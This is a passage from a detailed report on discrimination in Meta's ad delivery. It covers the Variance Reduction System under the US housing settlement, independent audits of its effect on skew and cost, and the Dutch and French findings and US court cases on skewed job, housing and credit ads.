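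Simulations by Imana and colleagues showed that errors in inferring race can hide skew from outside auditors. The size of the effect depends on the error rates, and Meta's may differ from those in the simulations. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta acknowledges the method misclassifies people, but it isn't clear whether the system accounts for this. They also cite a study of Uber users in which disparities estimated from inferred race were sometimes too large and sometimes too small, though the estimates could still help show which group was worse off. Such errors would be a serious weakness in a compliance test, because passing depends on the size of the gap.

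### What privacy noise adds

Meta adds random noise to its counts using differential privacy, a technique that makes it hard to learn anything about one person from a total. The noise matters most while an ad is running, because each round covers few impressions. If women receive 8 of 15 impressions, an error of three would change the count to 5 or 11, and the system might then adjust the bids in the wrong direction. The same error would hardly matter in a final count of 1,500 impressions.

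Meta accepts this loss of accuracy to keep demographic information out of the system. Imana and colleagues question whether the benefit justifies the loss. The method for estimating race is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can already make the same estimate. The compliance data also goes only to a reviewer and the government, not to advertisers. Noise also makes Meta's figures harder to check, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it.

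Imana and colleagues write that Meta disclosed neither the size of k nor the strength of its privacy protection to the public or the reviewer. But the reviewer's report states that a January 2023 agreement on the compliance targets defines the settings for the privacy noise, so the reviewer could probably see those settings even though the public couldn't.

### What the reviewer verified

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the government approved the choice. The settlement barred anyone who had worked for either side on the case from serving as reviewer. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. The first confirmed that Meta had met its initial targets, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

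The fifth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), found that Meta had met all eight targets between May and August 2024, by margins of 3.4 to 8 percentage points. Guidehouse used totals that Meta supplied to calculate each housing ad's variance, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly.

Two parties who apply the same formula to the same data should get exactly the same result, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic but doesn't show that the underlying counts were right. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created artificial data representing ten days of ads and used it to examine how Meta sampled users, estimated race and added noise.

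Guidehouse found several ways in which the calculation could affect the results:

- **Sampling.** Meta doesn't examine the whole eligible audience. It aims to sample 6,000 users, and Guidehouse considered 4,500 enough. Some daily samples had 385 users or fewer. With 385, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, as large as the stricter variance limit.
- **Noise.** Random errors push some ads below a variance limit and others above it. Noise would raise coverage if more ads were just above the limit than just below it, but Guidehouse found the opposite. It could also lower the measured variance of ads with few impressions, because Meta doesn't let noisy counts fall below zero.
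- **The 50% rule.** In the artificial data, coverage changed when Guidehouse used a different probability threshold for assigning race. It still judged Meta's threshold reasonable because researchers, companies and regulators commonly use it.
- **Missing impressions.** Meta left out some impressions when it didn't know a user's sex or location, or when an area or audience was too small.

Guidehouse calculated that the sampling problems and missing impressions, even combined, couldn't have changed whether Meta met its targets. This is good evidence that Meta didn't pass only because of these problems. The defense of the 50% rule is weaker, because a commonly used threshold may still be inaccurate for Meta's users.

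### What the reviewer couldn't see

Guidehouse had no data on individual users from the period it was checking. It received one set of totals for each ad, showing how many impressions went to each group and how many ads the eligible users in each group had seen. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse therefore had limited means to check whether the totals were accurate. Guidehouse also didn't run test ads, and Meta gave it no information about costs.

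The settlement allowed the reviewer, Guidehouse, to request more information and, if Meta refused, to start a process that could end in court. But this right covered only information needed to verify the coverage targets. The targets didn't include costs, so Guidehouse had no clear basis for demanding data on them. Meta could also mark information as confidential, and Guidehouse could then share it only with the government.

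If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the cause and describe a fix, but it wouldn't have faced an immediate penalty. The two sides could start the formal dispute process over missed targets only if Guidehouse found that Meta had fallen short for two four-month periods in a row.

### After court supervision

The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. No public record appears to confirm whether the parties extended it or whether Meta has kept the system running since.

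The last clear evidence that the system was in use is from July 2025, when *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a paper for the nonprofit Upturn, described it as applying to every ad that an advertiser labeled as housing, employment or credit. Meta's rules for housing advertisers, updated in May 2026, still limited targeting and banned lookalike audiences but didn't mention the system. The omission is weak evidence either way, because the rules cover how to place ads and the system doesn't require advertisers to do anything.

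The government's public updates stop even earlier. The Justice Department's case summary, dated January 21, 2025, lists only the five Guidehouse reports. The local federal prosecutors' page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, dates from three days later. Under the settlement's schedule, Guidehouse was due to check five more periods before supervision ended, the last running to April 2026. There may be later reports that these pages don't list.

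If the settlement ended on schedule, it no longer requires Meta to run the system, meet the coverage targets or pay a reviewer. Meta must still obey the Fair Housing Act. The government permanently gave up its claims from before the settlement, but its promise not to bring related lawsuits lasted only as long as the agreement. It could therefore sue over housing ads that Meta delivers after the settlement ends.

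Meta has reasons to keep the system, including the risk of another lawsuit and the money it has already spent on development. It also has a reason to drop it, because advertisers might move to platforms without similar safeguards if only one platform restricted its ads, as Meta warned in its technical paper. Meta kept the 2019 targeting limits beyond their original three-year term, but this is weak evidence of what it will do, because the 2022 settlement required it to keep those limits for housing ads.

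## An independent test of the settlement's remedy

Guidehouse checked Meta's calculations but didn't run any ads of its own. In 2025, Imana and colleagues published the first outside test of the Variance Reduction System on real ads. They bought pairs of identical ads, switched the system on for one ad in each pair, and compared who saw the ads and how much it cost to reach them. They also found three ways that Meta could comply with the settlement's terms without giving more people access to housing ads.

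### Gaps in the terms

The settlement counts impressions instead of people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each get half of the impressions. If their eligible ratios are also half, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women saw the ad.

Less extreme differences can matter too. In Lambrecht and Tucker's test, men received 28% more impressions than women, but the ad reached about 44% more men than women. If Facebook had equalized the impressions and each woman had still seen the ad just as often, the ad would have reached roughly 12% more men than women.

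The settlement also counts every ad equally, so an ad with just over a thousand impressions affects Meta's coverage as much as one with a million. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 81% must be within the 10% limit for race. Under the terms, the other 19% can exceed the limit, even if they are the largest campaigns.

To estimate how much this could leave out, Imana and colleagues used political ads, because Meta publishes figures on their spending and audiences. They sampled almost 33,000 US ads from 2024, each with at least 300 impressions. Together the ads had 1.3 billion impressions.

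| Ads allowed to miss the limit | Share of impressions if chosen at random | Share of impressions if they are the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (race, 10% limit) | 19% | 78.9% |
| 39% (race, 5% limit) | 39% | 90.3% |

These figures show what the terms allow, and there is no evidence that Meta exempted large ads. Impressions may also be less concentrated among housing ads than among political ads, though the researchers say their assumption fits other data Meta has published.

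Guidehouse's results for early 2024 are slightly reassuring. Among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 82.9% met the 10% limit for race, compared with 81.4% of all ads with at least 300 impressions. But at the prices the researchers paid in their own tests, 1,000 impressions cost only about $13, so this comparison is weak evidence about the largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues recommend applying the coverage targets separately to ads of different sizes.

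The terms don't forbid leveling down either, because coverage depends only on each group's share of impressions, not on the total number.

Ebadolahi adds that the system doesn't protect against discrimination based on a combination of traits. In an extreme case, Meta could show an ad only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. The ad could then have zero variance by both sex and race, even though no Black women or white men saw it.

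### Switching the system on

Because the system runs only on labeled ads, the researchers could turn it on or off by adding or omitting the housing label. They used pairs of ads for things other than housing, since omitting the label from a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules. They labeled one ad in each pair as housing, which Meta doesn't appear to reject.

They chose six ads, mostly because they expected Meta to deliver them unequally:

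- a hair product associated with Black women
- golf, which is associated with white men
- Arizona State University and Colorado State University, both of which had appeared in the earlier audit of college ads
- an insurance product
- a financial product

The researchers tested each ad for skew by race and by sex, and repeated each test with three audiences, for 36 pairs in total. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They inferred viewers' race from their location, as in earlier audits. To save money, they skipped the usual second run with the areas swapped, which had made little difference before.

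Each ad had a $20 budget and ran for 24 hours with the goal of getting clicks. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions, and each received at least 1,100.

The researchers showed the two ads in each pair to separate audiences so that the ads wouldn't bid against each other. This gave them less control than earlier paired-ad audits had, because other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other. They drew the audiences at random, so such differences should largely cancel out over 36 pairs but could distort the result of any single pair. The housing label might also affect delivery in some way besides switching on the system, and outsiders can't check whether it does.

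### Estimating Meta's target

To calculate variance, the researchers needed each ad's eligible ratio, which only Meta knows. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of all ads with the system switched on. This gave a target of 42% Black and 58% white users, and 45% men and 55% women.

The method is partly circular because it compares the ads with their own average. If the system had steered every ad toward the wrong target, the ads would still have appeared to have little variance.

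The researchers checked the estimate against the accounts Meta had matched to their lists. Meta's audience size estimates put the matched users at 43% Black and 45% men, almost the same as the estimated target. Match rates don't show how active each group is, which also affects the real eligible ratio, but the close agreement suggests the estimate is about right.

### The effect on skew

In the race tests, all 18 ads had a variance above 10% without the system. With it, all 18 were below 10%, and 15 were below 5%. In the tests for sex, 15 of 18 ads had a variance below 5% even without the system, so it had less to correct.

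This is good evidence that the system reduces racial skew in ads labeled as housing, and it doesn't rely on Meta's compliance data. A small error in the estimated target couldn't explain an improvement this large. If the target was a 42% Black audience, every uncorrected ad in the race tests missed it by more than 10 percentage points.

Meta had already found a similar effect in its own two-week experiment, which Timmaraju and colleagues reported in 2023. They compared ordinary delivery with two versions of the system and counted how many housing ads exceeded the 10% variance limit.

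| Version | Reduction in ads missing the limit for sex | Reduction in ads missing the limit for race |
|---|---|---|
| Can only raise bids | 54% | 30% |
| Can raise or lower bids | 76% | 54% |

These percentages help estimate how skewed housing ads would be without the system, which the compliance reports don't show. In early 2024, 18.6% of housing ads with at least 300 impressions missed the 10% limit for race. If the system was as effective then as in Meta's experiment, between 27% and 40% would have missed it otherwise, depending on the version. This estimate is rough because Meta may have changed the system after the experiment.

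The results of Meta's experiment cover only variance. They don't include reach, revenue or what advertisers paid.

### Job and credit ads

The settlement's targets don't cover job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues reran the hair product ad with employment and credit labels, using three audiences for each label, to see whether the system worked as well for those categories.

| Label on the hair product ad | Black users' share of impressions |
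|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The job and credit versions remained well outside the 10% limit, which would allow a share of up to 52% if the target is 42%. Even if that target is somewhat wrong, the housing label reduced the Black share by at least 11 points more than the other labels did.

Meta may have chosen a weaker correction for job and credit ads, or it may have had more trouble applying the system to them. The researchers tested only one ad, which wasn't really for a job or a loan, so the result may not hold for most ads in these categories. The result is still concerning because earlier audits found severe skew in job ads. Imana and colleagues want Meta to publish its targets for these ads so that outsiders can check whether it meets those targets.

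### Fewer people for the same money

On average, switching the system on also reduced the number of people ads reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%.

These are largely the same finding, because both ads in a pair had the same budget. If $20 reaches 1,000 people, each person costs 2 cents. If it reaches only 902, each costs about 2.22 cents, or about 11% more. For a landlord whose budget would normally reach 50,000 people, a 9.82% reduction means about 4,900 fewer people see the ad.

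The system sometimes reduced an ad's reach in both groups, not only in the one that had been seeing more of it. In the six tests of the hair product ad, it reduced the number of Black users and women who saw the ad, as intended. But in one of the three race tests and all three sex tests, the other group's reach fell as well. Baumann and colleagues had predicted this leveling down from simulations, and here it occurred with real ads. In a second race test, one group lost a substantial part of its reach without a matching gain for the other.

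The results for men and women may be partly a side effect of correcting for race. The system works on both traits at once, so an ad can lose both men and women while the system reduces the ad's racial skew.

The size of the bid adjustments may also contribute. In the version Timmaraju and colleagues describe, a raised bid would have put a housing ad at the top of about 40% of past auctions, while a lowered bid would have put it at the bottom of about 85%. With those settings, the system would be better at keeping an ad away from one group than at getting it to another.

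The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect. Imana and colleagues give the averages without a margin of error. They also chose ads that were likely to be skewed, so correcting a typical housing ad may cost less. But the system took a few hours to have an effect, so each ad ran for part of its single day with little correction. The cost of correction could be higher in a campaign that lasts for weeks, or lower if the system learns to adjust bids more efficiently.

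The original June 2025 version of the paper contained errors in the reach and cost figures for men. The researchers have since corrected them and say their conclusions didn't change. *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides the data from the experiments, so others can check the results.

### What Meta gained or lost

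Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passes the cost of fairness on to advertisers. Their results show that advertisers and users bear a cost, but don't rule out that Meta does too.

With a fixed budget, Meta could collect the same $20 whether the system was on or off. Its overall gain or loss depends on the other ads competing for the same slots. Suppose $20 buys 1,500 impressions without the system and 1,350 with it. Meta then has 150 more slots to sell, worth $2 at the original price. But if the system also gave the ad some slots for which rivals would have paid a total of $3 more, Meta would lose $1 overall. Only Meta has the auction records needed for this calculation with real ads.

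The test also couldn't show how advertisers would respond over time. To reach as many people as before, they would have to spend about 12% more. If most of them did, Meta's revenue from these ads would rise, but if they cut their budgets or moved to another platform, it would fall. Meta doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the study.

### Splitting the budget

The researchers then tried a simpler way to balance an audience. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad with Meta's system switched on, again in 36 tests.

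In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, and reached them at a lower cost. This suggests that at least part of the extra cost comes from how Meta built its system.

One possible reason is that a separate campaign can look for the cheapest people to reach within each group. Meta's system doesn't have data on any individual's sex or race, so it will sometimes raise a bid for the wrong person. Timmaraju and colleagues also describe using the same multiplier for every raised bid, even though some auctions need only a small increase and others a large one.

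The researchers compared budget splitting with Meta's system and not with ordinary delivery, so their results don't show that splitting is free. They reported reach and cost but not how balanced the resulting audiences were.

Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal reach. Suppose it costs 2 cents to reach a man and 2.5 cents to reach a woman. Spending $10 on each group reaches 500 men and 400 women. With the same $20, the advertiser could reach 444 of each by spending about $8.90 on men and $11.10 on women. When Corpus and Koenecke split a state agency's budget equally between men and women, men still received more impressions.

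### An earlier test with voters

Gelauff and colleagues had developed a more sophisticated version of budget splitting by 2020. They ran Facebook ads in Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, that invited residents to vote on how to spend part of their city's budget. They wanted the voters to match each city's population, which is harder than balancing who sees an ad.

Splitting a budget works only if each campaign reaches its intended group. In Durham, which was 37% Black, a campaign based on Facebook's labels for interest in African American culture brought in a group of voters that was only 21% Black. Even spending the whole budget on that campaign wouldn't have produced a representative group. A campaign that used a list of Black voters brought in a group that was 69% Black.

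In Greensboro, the researchers also replaced one campaign of about $100 a day with four campaigns of $25 a day, each aimed at a random quarter of the same list. The average cost per click rose and became less predictable. When they went back to the single campaign, its results were similar to those before the split, so the increase didn't come from people getting tired of the ad.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that four $5 campaigns were cheaper than one $20 ad. Gelauff and colleagues compared small campaigns with ordinary delivery, while Imana and colleagues compared them with an ad under Meta's system. Splitting could cost more than ordinary delivery and still cost less than an ad under Meta's system.

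The cost of small campaigns becomes a bigger problem as the number of groups grows. Two sexes and the four racial groups in Meta's system make eight combinations, and adding three age groups makes 24. Gelauff and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that puts groups needing similar levels of spending into the same campaign. They simulated it using data from Greensboro, with 12 groups defined by race, sex and age.

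| Number of campaigns | Minimum goal for each group | Groups that met the goal | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% of its population share | 10 of 12 | $32.07 |
| 2 | Its full population share | 9 of 12 | $43.67 |
| 4 | 70% of its population share | 12 of 12 | $25.09 |
| 4 | Its full population share | 11 of 12 | $34.02 |

Four campaigns achieved better balance than two at a lower cost, because the algorithm could direct money more precisely to the groups that needed it. Even with four campaigns, raising the goal from 70% to the full share increased the cost per vote by more than a third and left one group short of the goal.

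The simulation assumes that Facebook divides each campaign's budget among the groups in proportion to their size. In the real Greensboro campaigns, spending on a group ranged from about 0.4 to 1.6 times its proportional share, so real results would probably be less balanced.

Balancing some traits also doesn't balance the others. Women made up 61% of the Greensboro list of Black voters but 74% of the people who voted after seeing that campaign's ads.

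### Why advertisers can't easily do this themselves

Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach. Some voter records include race, but they leave out anyone who isn't registered to vote. Meta's targeting rules also prohibit separate campaigns by sex or race for housing, job and credit ads.

Gelauff and colleagues point out that some advertisers don't care enough about balance to accept a lower return on their spending. They also warn that a tool for reaching a particular group could help other advertisers exclude that group.

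Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets on advertisers' behalf. It already estimates users' race to measure variance, and it has tools that automatically divide an advertiser's budget. Advertisers would never need to see or choose the groups, which would reduce the risk of misuse.

But Meta would have to use people's sex and estimated race to decide which campaign could show them an ad, and it designed the Variance Reduction System to avoid doing that. Meta would also put some people in the wrong campaign because it would be estimating their race, so the results would probably be less accurate than in the test, where the researchers had each voter's recorded race.

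## Findings by courts and equality bodies

The 2022 settlement over US housing ads did not resolve whether Meta's ordinary ad delivery was illegal. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France considered the same question for job ads, in response to complaints based on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. Both found that Facebook's system indirectly discriminated by sex.

### Job ads open to every adult

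Global Witness first ran job ads in the UK in 2021. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw an ad for nursery nurses. Global Witness also submitted job ads that excluded women or people over 55. Facebook asked the group to confirm that it was following the company's non-discrimination policy, then approved the ads. The group withdrew them before they ran.

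The complaints relied on a larger set of tests. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) describes ads open to all adults who lived in a given country or had recently been there. The group asked Facebook to find people likely to click through to the job listing. Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann said in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that the ads were for real vacancies on the job site Indeed and used gender-neutral pictures and wording. *Facebook faces new allegations of gender discrimination* (Duffy and Dotto, 2023) reports that the French and Dutch ads ran over two-day periods between February and April 2023.

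The table combines the 2021 results with later ones from Duffy and Dotto and from Ekklesia, a British news site. The six countries are France, India, Ireland, the Netherlands, South Africa and the UK.

| Job | Where the ad ran | Women's share of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | UK, 2021 | 4% |
| Mechanic | Six countries combined | 9% |
| Chef | Netherlands | 21% |
| Pilot | UK, 2021 | 25% |
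| Pilot | France | About 25% |
| Pilot | South Africa | 45% |
| Psychologist | India | 39% |
| Psychologist | UK, 2021 | 77% |
| Psychologist | France | 88% |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries combined | 79% |
| Nursery nurse | UK, 2021 | 95% |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% |

As in the paired-ad audits, competitive spillover can't explain this pattern by itself, since the Dutch receptionist ad reached almost nobody but women.

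The Indian psychologist ad may fit the stereotype even though women made up only 39% of its audience. Men make up roughly three-quarters of Facebook's users in India, so Facebook could still have favored women. Global Witness didn't report the makeup of each eligible audience, so comparisons between countries are less reliable than comparisons between jobs in the same country.

The jobs also required different qualifications, so the tests can't rule out that Facebook was responding to differences in who was qualified. The paired-ad audits of delivery drivers and sales jobs are better evidence on that point.

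### How the Dutch case shifted the burden to Meta

In June 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under Dutch equal treatment law. On February 18, 2025, the Institute found in Opinion 2025-17 that Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook ads in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job ads to Dutch users.

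Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Ajansı, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the case anyway. The Institute classified showing job ads on Facebook as a service, and Dutch law forbids service providers to discriminate by gender, as Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, explained in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* (2025).

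People who complain of discrimination rarely have access to the other side's records. Dutch and EU law therefore require them only to present facts that make discrimination plausible. The other side must then prove that it didn't discriminate or that it had a sufficient justification. The Institute decided that Global Witness's figures were enough to create a presumption of discrimination.

Meta didn't overcome it. According to Bannor, the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses data such as age, interests, location and gender. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025) reports that the Institute noted Meta hadn't disproved that the gender data could encourage stereotyping. Meta's main public response had been that it didn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but this didn't address these tests because Global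 Witness hadn't tried to do so.

The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take steps to counteract it. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* connects this duty to how the algorithm learns from clicks. If more men click on mechanic ads, the algorithm shows more of those ads to men, and women have fewer chances to click. Meta failed to show that it was doing enough to prevent this.

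An earlier case shows that an organization can rebut such a presumption. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), which the Institute commissioned, describes the Institute's 2022 interim finding that software for monitoring students during online exams could indirectly discriminate by race if it was worse at detecting darker-skinned faces. In 2023, the Institute cleared the university involved, which had produced records suggesting that the student who complained hadn't had more trouble than others. Meta could in principle have produced similar evidence from its delivery logs.

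The complaint against Meta also alleged age discrimination, because Facebook had shown some ads much more to certain age groups than to others. The Institute did not find age discrimination.

### The defense that users' interests explain delivery

When Global Witness published its UK results in 2021, Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". On this view, the algorithm shows ads for mechanic jobs to more men because it learns from what users do, and men and women behave differently.

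Indirect discrimination is legal in the Netherlands if it has an objective justification. Weerts explains that the aim must be legitimate, and the means must be suitable and necessary for achieving it. The means are necessary if the benefit is in proportion to the harm and no less harmful method is available.

Meta's argument is strongest on the first two requirements. Helping employers find applicants is a legitimate aim, and predicting clicks is a plausible way to pursue it. Necessity is harder to prove, because Meta had already extended its Variance Reduction System to job ads in the US. Meta could reply that the system reduces an ad's reach, but when Imana and colleagues tested splitting the budget, it usually reached more people.

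Differences in behavior can also be real without justifying unequal treatment. In 2011, the EU's highest court struck down an open-ended exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on statistics. Similarly, an accurate prediction that most women aren't looking for work as mechanics doesn't help a woman who is. The comparison is imperfect because insurers used sex directly, while the Institute treated Facebook's practice as indirect discrimination.

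A correction could itself raise a legal problem. Weerts notes that Dutch law generally bans the direct use of protected traits, with an exception for measures that help women or ethnic minorities overcome real disadvantages. Meta might rely on that exception to show women more ads for mechanic jobs. The exception doesn't mention men, so it would be a poor basis for showing them more ads for preschool teaching jobs. A system that adjusts delivery without using anyone's sex would have less need for the exception.

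### The French decision

The Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, in response to a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. It found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (quoted in HCAMag, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, 2025) and classified this as indirect discrimination.

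The French rights watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France deliver job ads without discrimination, and gave them three months to report what they had done. Meta rejected the decision and said it was "assessing our options", according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* (2025).

Eight months before this finding, the Dutch Institute had found that a platform's algorithm discriminated by gender. The complainants told reporters that the later finding appeared to be the first of its kind by a European regulator.

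### What the European decisions can compel

Neither decision forces Meta to change anything. HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* (2025) reported that the Dutch Institute had "ordered" the company to change its algorithm, but the Institute's opinions aren't legally binding. Dotto reported that a court would have to consider the opinion if the complainants took the case further. A Dutch lawyer told her that the opinion could also lead to fines from the country's data protection regulator. The complainants had also asked the data protection authorities in both countries to investigate.

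The Défenseur des droits, the French watchdog, can formally instruct anyone who ignores its recommendation to act by a deadline, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). If they ignore that too, it can publish a special report that names them. It can also give its analysis to a court hearing a related case, as it did in 120 of its 268 decisions in 2025.

The French deadline passed in January 2026. There appears to be no public record that Meta has changed how it delivers job ads in either country, that the French watchdog has issued a formal instruction, or that anyone has taken Meta to court over the Dutch opinion. Anadolu Ajansı reported no such step when it reviewed both cases on October 16, 2026.

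### Why a finding isn't a measurement

The Dutch finding establishes that the skew was large enough to require an explanation and that Meta didn't give an adequate one. It is weaker evidence about what caused the skew, because a company can lose either because it discriminated or because it declined to hand over records that would have cleared it.

The finding also doesn't separate relevance optimization from competitive spillover. That distinction wasn't necessary because indirect discrimination depends on a practice's effect and justification. The case produced no measure of how many people missed a job they would have taken, or of what fairer delivery would cost Meta.

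Weerts concludes that some fairness measures partly overlap with the legal test for discrimination but can never replace a court's judgment of the context. An ad that fails statistical parity may be legal if the platform has a good enough reason. A platform may also achieve parity between men and women and still break the law, for instance by deliberately excluding women over 50.

### Cases in the United States

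American courts have so far mainly decided whether lawsuits over ad delivery can proceed, not whether the delivery discriminates. When deciding whether a case can proceed, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would be illegal. A ruling that lets a case continue is therefore not evidence that the claims are true.

In *Liapes v. Facebook*, Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Californian, argued that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. Her case covers both the targeting options Facebook gave insurers and Facebook's delivery algorithm. She sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires businesses to treat customers equally and generally covers only intentional discrimination.

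A trial court dismissed the case, but a California appeals court revived it in September 2023. It reasoned that if Facebook knowingly used age and sex to decide who saw ads, as Liapes claimed, that could count as intentional discrimination even if Facebook had no hostility toward women or older people. The state's supreme court declined to review the decision, and the case returned to the trial court. No court appears to have ruled since then on whether Facebook discriminated. The law allows at least $4,000 in damages for each violation, which could total a very large sum in a class action.

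In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta*, a civil rights group in Washington, DC, alleges that Meta disproportionately shows for-profit college ads to Black users and public university ads to white users. Imana and colleagues found the same pattern in their audit. The group sued in the city's Superior Court in February 2025. The court let the case go forward in mid-2025, and there appears to have been no verdict since.

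The third case is a complaint to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal job discrimination law. Real Women in Trucking, an organization of women truck drivers, filed it in December 2022. The group's lawyers at Gupta Wessler cited a truck driver ad whose audience was 6% women and 11% people aged 55 or over. Among all users interested in job hunting, 54% were women and 28% were 55 or over.

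Compared with those users, women's chance of being in the ad's audience relative to men's was

(6 ÷ 54) ÷ (94 ÷ 46) = 0.05

so men were about 18 times as likely to be in it. The same calculation makes people aged 55 or over about a third as likely as younger people. Job hunters in general are a crude standard for a truck driving job, because most of them, men included, aren't looking to drive trucks. But the gap is so large that a better standard would probably not remove it.

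EEOC complaints are confidential, and the EEOC has announced no decision on this one. In September 2025 the agency told staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact. That may have ended its work on this complaint, unless the complaint also includes a strong enough claim of intentional discrimination. The truckers would also have to show that the law applies to Meta, since the main federal ban on job discrimination covers employers, employment agencies and unions but doesn't mention advertising platforms. The age claim faces a further obstacle because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims over age.

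### Immunity for other people's content

Before the internet, American publishers could be liable for sorting job ads by sex. In 1973, the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the *Pittsburgh Press* from printing help-wanted ads in separate columns for men and women. The newspaper had chosen where to put the ads, though it hadn't written them.

Online platforms have a defense that print newspapers lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a landlord writes "no children" in an online ad, the landlord is responsible for those words and the platform usually isn't.

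Skewed delivery is a harder case because the ad itself may be harmless. For example, an employer provides a neutral job ad, and the platform decides to show it mostly to men. Plaintiffs argue that they are suing over the platform's own decision. Platforms reply that publishers decide who sees which content, so a lawsuit over delivery treats them as publishers.

The main precedent for plaintiffs is a 2008 federal appeals ruling about Roommates.com, a website that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and then used the answers to match them. The court held that the website had helped create the allegedly illegal content and so wasn't immune under Section 230. In *Liapes*, the California court applied similar reasoning to Facebook's ad tools and its algorithm. In 2023, a federal appeals court also allowed a lawsuit over Facebook's housing ads to continue. The nonprofit Upturn,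 which published Ebadolahi's paper on the Variance Reduction System, has argued in a court brief that Section 230 shouldn't fully protect Facebook's ad platform from a California anti-discrimination law.

Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms' algorithmic recommendations. Federal appeals courts ruled for Facebook in 2019 and 2025 in cases about violent extremism, treating its recommendations as ordinary publishing. Another ruled in 2024 that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendations to a child because they were the company's own speech. The Supreme Court did not decide the question when it came up in 2023. Those cases were about recommending harmful content, while people who miss an opportunity ad complain that they weren't shown something useful. This may help them in court, since they don't need to argue that anything in the ad was illegal.

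### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop prioritizing disparate impact cases and to review existing cases and rules that relied on the idea. In the order, Trump argued that disparate impact pushes businesses to consider race to avoid lawsuits, when they should treat people as individuals. Meta had raised a related concern about using different standards for different groups in its technical paper on the Variance Reduction System.

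The retreat matters for ad delivery cases because they often depend on discriminatory effects, and because federal agencies can demand records that private plaintiffs struggle to get.

In 2024, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) published guidance on how ad platforms could break the Fair Housing Act through targeting and delivery. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, and in January 2026 it proposed removing its disparate impact rules and leaving the matter to courts. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact, so tenants and civil rights groups can still sue on that basis even without HUD's rules.

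**Credit.** In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it, so a change in the rule would matter more for credit than for housing. Lenders can't discourage people from applying because of a protected trait, but under the proposal, aiming an encouraging ad at one group wouldn't count as discouraging the people who didn't receive it.

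Both rules were still proposals at the start of 2026 and may have become final since. The EEOC, by contrast, changed which cases it pursues. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main job discrimination law in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits, but they must pay for experts and fight to get the records themselves.

### What state law still allows

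Some state and local laws define discrimination more broadly than federal law does. The District of Columbia's Human Rights Act bans practices that have a discriminatory effect and covers education, which lets the Equal Rights Center challenge the delivery of college ads. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules covering jobs, housing and lending.

California updated its employment rules in October 2025 to cover automated decision systems, and the examples in the rules include software that directs job ads to particular groups. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in recruitment if it has a discriminatory effect. Both sets of rules are aimed mainly at employers, who may have no way of knowing who Meta showed their ads to.

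State law doesn't always make a case easier. Liapes must prove intentional discrimination under the Unruh Act, so a skewed audience won't be enough evidence on its own. If Facebook removed age and sex data from its models, a case that depends on its use of those data could also become harder to bring, even if the audience stayed just as skewed.

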